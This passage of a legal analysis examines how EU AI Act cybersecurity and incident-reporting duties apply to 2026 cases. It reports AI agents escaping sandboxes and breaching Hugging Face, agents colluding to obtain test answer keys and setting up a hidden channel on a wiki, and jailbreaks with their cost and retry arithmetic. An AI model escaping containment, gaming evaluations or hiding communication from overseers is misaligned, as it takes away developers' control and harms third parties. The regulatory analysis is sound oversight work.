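The two sets of results for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible. AISI's experts attacked pre-launch versions, and OpenAI then addressed what they found. FAR.AI assumed a low-skilled attacker using its toolkit, and it warns that expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. Its figures are useful for comparing models, but they do not set an upper limit on what a skilled attacker could do.

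A universal jailbreak matters more than a narrow one because serious hacking takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that an attack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each one requires a separate jailbreak. If each of 100 steps had a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of completing all of them without a block would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But an attacker who can try again after each refusal would need only about 105 attempts on average to complete the 100 steps. The protection therefore depends on the provider noticing repeated blocks and closing the account, as Anthropic eventually did with GTG-1002.

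### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

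The directive concerned exports, but a jailbreak seems to have prompted it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not obviously explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own account.

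Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that a rule of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure does not cover other jailbreaks. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

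### What a demand for robust safeguards could include

No duty can sensibly require safeguards that never fail. Anthropic, which would benefit from a lenient standard, considers full resistance to jailbreaks probably impossible. Tests by AISI, which has no such interest, also suggest this. Measure 5.1 requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently" robust, and "adequate" in Article 55(1)(d) is similarly flexible. Even on the broad reading, then, a single successful jailbreak would be poor evidence of a breach.

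The broad reading could become much stricter if the Commission judged safeguards by whether they withstand the external attacker in the Code's glossary, a team of ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 for jailbreaking the best-defended models is less than 2% of that budget, and AISI's testers needed only hours. Providers probably could not promise that their safeguards would hold against such a team, although many could plausibly protect their model weights from it. This is a practical reason to treat safeguards and weight security separately, however the recital is worded.

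A better test would measure a jailbreak's severity. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The baseline for existing abilities changes over time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. The weaker-model exemption in the Code uses a similar comparison, but the scale applies it to one capability at a time, which avoids exempting a model that is weak overall but dangerous in one field. However, a developer designed the scale, so the AI Office would have to check the scores itself.

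The AI Office could also compare providers. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A provider whose safeguards can be broken for $58, while competitors' safeguards withstand the same toolkit, can hardly claim that nothing better was available. On the narrow and middle readings, that comparison would support a case under point (b), provided that the Commission could show what systemic risk the model's answers created. It would also help to prove negligence, especially if the provider had seen the results and had not changed its safeguards.

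## AI models that break into other organisations' systems

The GTG-1002 hackers chose which organisations Claude attacked. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without anyone directing them to, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Providers test how well their models can hack because Article 55(1) requires them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and these tests are not supposed to involve real systems. Article 55(1)(d) requires protection for the model, so it is not clear that a provider breaches it by failing to protect others from the model.

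### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a significant breach of its systems, which it said an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model during an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

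The agents reached Hugging Face's production environment, the live systems behind its service. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed a "limited set of internal datasets and several credentials", according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. According to IAPP, they were trying to get the answer key to their test, but METR concluded that they mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

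### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reported that the incidents went back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

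OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to hold them, while Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake. Google reported a similar case on 18 September, in which a Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

### The model as an insider

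The *Code of Practice* defines insider threats in its glossary as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to an organisation's sensitive resources, and gives self-exfiltration as an example. Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Every signatory's Security Goal must therefore cover threats from its own models as well as from its staff.

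The glossary defines self-exfiltration as a model's access to, or transfer of, its own weights or associated assets from secure storage. Models do not normally have that access, because servers load the weights and do the calculations, and the model only produces output. The risk arises when a provider gives a model tools that can reach the stored weights, such as the ability to run programs inside the company's network. Read literally, the definition covers access even if the model does not send the weights anywhere.

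If a model copied itself to an outside computer, the provider would have no more control over that copy than over stolen weights. The Code's remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching other systems.

OpenAI's agents fit part of the definition. They were AI systems running on the company's own machines, and they escaped from a sandbox, the measure that Appendix 4.4 lists. Whether they were "hostile" is less clear. They acted against Hugging Face but not against OpenAI, and the glossary does not specify whom the operation must be hostile to. The examples give little help, because an agent trying to do well in a test is not hostile to the company running it in the way that an industrial spy is hostile to an employer.

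Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxing as a way to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, but none of the accounts reports that OpenAI's agents reached or copied any weights. OpenAI could argue that it met the security objective even though the sandbox failed, if it had secured the weights by other means. The AI Office could fairly answer that a failed sandbox is poor evidence that the weights were safe, and ask what else protected the stored weights from the agents.

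### Whether containing a model is part of protecting it

Security measures can protect a model's weights from theft without stopping the model from attacking another organisation. If the weights take up one terabyte and the provider limits outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 116 days, which would defeat almost any thief. But an agent attacking another company's server could send 70,000 commands of two kilobytes each in about 23 minutes, so the limit would hardly slow it down.

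Commitment 6 deals with risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. In the Hugging Face case, nobody released or stole the model, and it was the model that gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems. This supports the view that containment lies outside Article 55(1)(d) on the narrow reading.

Appendix 1.4 of the Code also lists "loss of control" as a separate systemic risk, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it gives include misalignment with human intent, deception and self-replication. The Code includes "lawlessness" and colluding with other AI models among the tendencies that may create systemic risk. These describe the Hugging Face incident better than any part of Commitment 6 does. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quotes a Commission statement that also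 names loss of control and cyber offence as separate systemic risks.

The separate heading is weak evidence that loss of control falls outside Commitment 6, however, because Appendix 1.4 lists kinds of harm, whereas Commitment 6 lists ways a model can get into the wrong hands. Model theft is a security matter even though a stolen model could help someone build a chemical weapon, a harm with its own heading in Appendix 1.4. Loss of control can also result from a security failure, such as self-exfiltration. The better argument against applying Commitment 6 to the Hugging Face case is that it involved none of the commitment's three routes.

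Recital 115 gives some support to the view that the cybersecurity obligation covers these break-ins. It mentions the circumvention of safety measures without specifying who does the circumventing, and a model that gets out of its sandbox has circumvented a safety measure in the ordinary sense. The Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity also helps a little, since Hugging Face is plainly one of the "other persons affected by cyber threats". But Article 55(1)(d) specifies protection "for the model", which weakens the argument from that definition.

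An agent that escapes from a test environment may enter the provider's own network before it reaches anyone else's. It could then damage the servers that train or run the model, which are part of the physical infrastructure that Article 55(1)(d) protects. If the escape puts those servers or the model's weights at risk, the narrow reading of point (d) covers it, whatever the agent later does to other organisations' systems.

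| Event | Narrow reading of point (d) | Broad reading | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies its own weights to an outside computer | Covered | Covered | Commitment 6 |
| A model sabotages the training of its successor | Covered | Covered | Commitment 6 |
| A model gets out of its sandbox and attacks another company | Covered only if the escape endangers the weights or servers | Covered | Commitment 5, and 6 if the sandbox also guards the weights |
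| A misconfigured test lets a model attack another company | The same | Doubtful, because the model circumvented nothing | Commitment 5 |

Anthropic's case is harder for the broad reading because the models used an open connection, so there was no working barrier to circumvent. It would be odd if a provider breached point (d) by building a weak sandbox but not by forgetting to close one. The misconfiguration could be treated as equivalent to an accidental leak, which Recital 115 includes, but the models gained internet access and were not themselves leaked.

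Point (b) covers both cases without a strained reading, because it expressly extends to risks from a model's development. It also suits the way providers run these tests. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires evaluation teams to have access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, so that they can find out what the model can do without them. Refusals may therefore be weak or missing during a test of hacking ability, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main safeguard for third parties. A provider that accidentally connects such a version to the internet has a serious gap in its risk mitigation. Appendix 3.4 also calls for signatories to take "appropriate security measures for the evaluations", but it ties these to risks to the model's own security.

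### Whether the Act reaches models under test

Neither point helps if the Act does not apply, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market. The exclusion does not extend to real-world testing (MLex, 2026), but that phrase most naturally means a trial that the developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, so it does not easily cover a model's escape.

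Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) reports conflicting views on whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes "and then it has an impact on the EU market", as with Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU, and Euronews reported that the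 Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The Commission has explained its position differently at other times. In early September it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Later that month it told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. In October its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the rules could be enforced from the testing phase onwards against any provider that suffered a loss of control affecting the internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

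These explanations have different weaknesses. Internal use is a good basis when a company relies on an unreleased model for daily work such as writing software, because the company is then using the model as a product. It is a weaker basis when the company is only testing the model. The lifecycle explanation works for a model that later reaches the market, but a model that never does may have no "provider" in the Act's sense, since the definition depends on placing a model on the market. The effects explanation makes sense as policy, because people in the EU suffer the same harm whatever the model's commercial status. But the Act's duties depend on supplying a model, which a company does not do when its agent escapes.

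Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a similar point in Soares's article. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". He compares it with the Product Liability Directive, the EU law on compensation for defective products, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want a model to escape, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

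Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered escaped models. He argued that the risk arises with a model's "technological availability", before the company makes it available to the public. Four members, including Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, warned that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to such doubts by saying that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world. He was describing what the Act ought to achieve, and did not identify the wording that would achieve it.

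The Commission would have a firmer basis for acting on the commercial models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI released it that same month. Anthropic sells Opus models and had supplied Mythos 5 to selected partners since June. If a model is on the EU market, its provider must meet the Article 55 duties for it, and the Code's glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards, and the signatory's own use, as part of the same model. The Commission could therefore act on the released models without deciding what the exemption means for the others. The companies would reply that the released models played a small part. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Timing could also matter, even by a few days,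 because the Commission would have to establish whether each model was already on sale when it broke in.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason to expect this would be that the Hugging Face incident involved both released and unreleased models. If only unreleased models carried out an attack, the Commission would have only the disputed arguments to rely on.

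Even if the Act applies, the Commission's strongest powers are of little use against an unreleased model, because a company cannot withdraw a model from the EU market if it was never on sale there or otherwise made available. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators specify the mitigation they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. Fines are also uncertain, because the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July took place before the article on fines began to apply on 2 August 2026. A fine would probably have to rest on failures that continued after that date.

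### Five days to report

The reporting duty is separate from the protection duty and fits these incidents better, because its wording describes an attack by a model more closely than the theft of one. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, signatories must send an initial report within five days if they know, or suspect with reasonable likelihood, that their model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks".

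The five days start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the breach happens. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI linked them to the attack on 20 July, which would put the deadline at 25 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI therefore seems to have met the deadline, if what it told the Commission counted as a report.

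An initial report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, what the signatory has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any failures or circumventions of the signatory's safeguards. That analysis could be the AI Office's best evidence of whether the fault lay in containment, security or both.

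Providers have not handled every incident in the same way.

| Incident in 2026 | What the models did | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Accessed internal data sets and credentials | Information from OpenAI before it went public |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Breached three organisations | Information from Anthropic before it went public |
| RubyGems, a registry for Ruby software, May | Left a test environment and interacted with the registry | No report from OpenAI, as the Commission has admitted |
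| German wiki, spring | Took over a dormant site for two months and posted about 18,000 messages | A report from OpenAI, on a date the Commission will not give |

Soares is the source for the RubyGems case and TNW for the wiki case. In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents used the site to message one another. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable harm, and the Code does not define "serious", so TNW argues that no deadline obviously applied. This gap matters because setting up a hidden channel is an early sign of lost control, and a regulator would want to know about it before the agents do damage. The Code defines a near miss as an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. It requires signatories to update their Model Report if near misses involving the model or a similar one have seriously undermined their case that the risks are acceptable, but it sets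 no five-day deadline for doing so.

Incidents also have to be noticed before they can be reported. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki. Measure 9.1 partly addresses this by requiring signatories to review media reports, social media and research papers for signs of incidents, which could reveal ones their own monitoring missed.

Providers that have not signed the Code must still report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c), but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. They would have to decide whether an intrusion such as the one at Hugging Face amounted to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A company whose model read a few data sets could plausibly conclude that the intrusion was neither.

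### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, but sources disagree about the date. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the Office, gives 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right for the first batch, because a Commission spokesman said by 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) quotes the post and reports that the Commission confirmed the requests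 on 1 September.

One set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned the models' safety and security. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen described the security questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission wanted to be sure that developers had good cybersecurity and physical infrastructure protection for their models. She said the main point was how they reduce the risk of "humans or AI" stealing the model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a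 model after release.

It is unclear how closely the requests were connected with the summer's incidents. Euronews reported that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the two incidents, and that the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Commission has not said this publicly. When journalists asked Regnier about the incidents, he said the Commission took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but gave no details. Virkkunen described the requests as general questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring, and repeated this at a summit in Dublin in October. Most likely, the incidents influenced the timing and perhaps the choice of recipients, while the questions covered the Article 55 duties more widely. Euronews may also know of follow-up questions that the Commission has not made public.

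Little was known about the replies by December. In October the Commission said that its rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but Regnier declined to describe it. According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores a request or gives an incorrect or misleading answer faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches Article 55. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission had not announced a fine or a finding of breach against either company. Its most visible later steps were the exchanges with OpenAI over the wiki report and an October meeting between Virkkunen and the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. Euronews reported that the experts were worried that leading developers had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

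### What the questions suggest about the duty

Virkkunen's summary of the security questions centres on theft and mentions both things that Article 55(1)(d) protects, the model and its physical infrastructure. It covers theft by a person or by an AI, which matches the Code's treatment of self-exfiltration as an insider threat. She did not mention jailbreaks or attacks on other companies among the security questions, and she listed monitoring of customers' use and external evaluation as separate topics. This is close to the narrow reading, extended to cover self-exfiltration.

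The Commission's statement to Soares also supports this reading. When the Commission said that the duties last for a model's whole life, it referred to the duty in point (b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including potential loss of control".

The Commission is working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so it evidently regards them as some kind of cybersecurity problem. If Euronews is right that the requests were about the incidents, the security questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may have covered how the companies isolate models during testing, which would strengthen the case that point (d) covers containment. Virkkunen's summary of the questionnaire, given in an interview, also does not bind the AI Office or the Court of Justice. A provider that receives the next request should still expect to explain how it stops its models from accessing their own weights,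 and would be wise to prepare to explain how it stops them from breaking into other organisations' systems.
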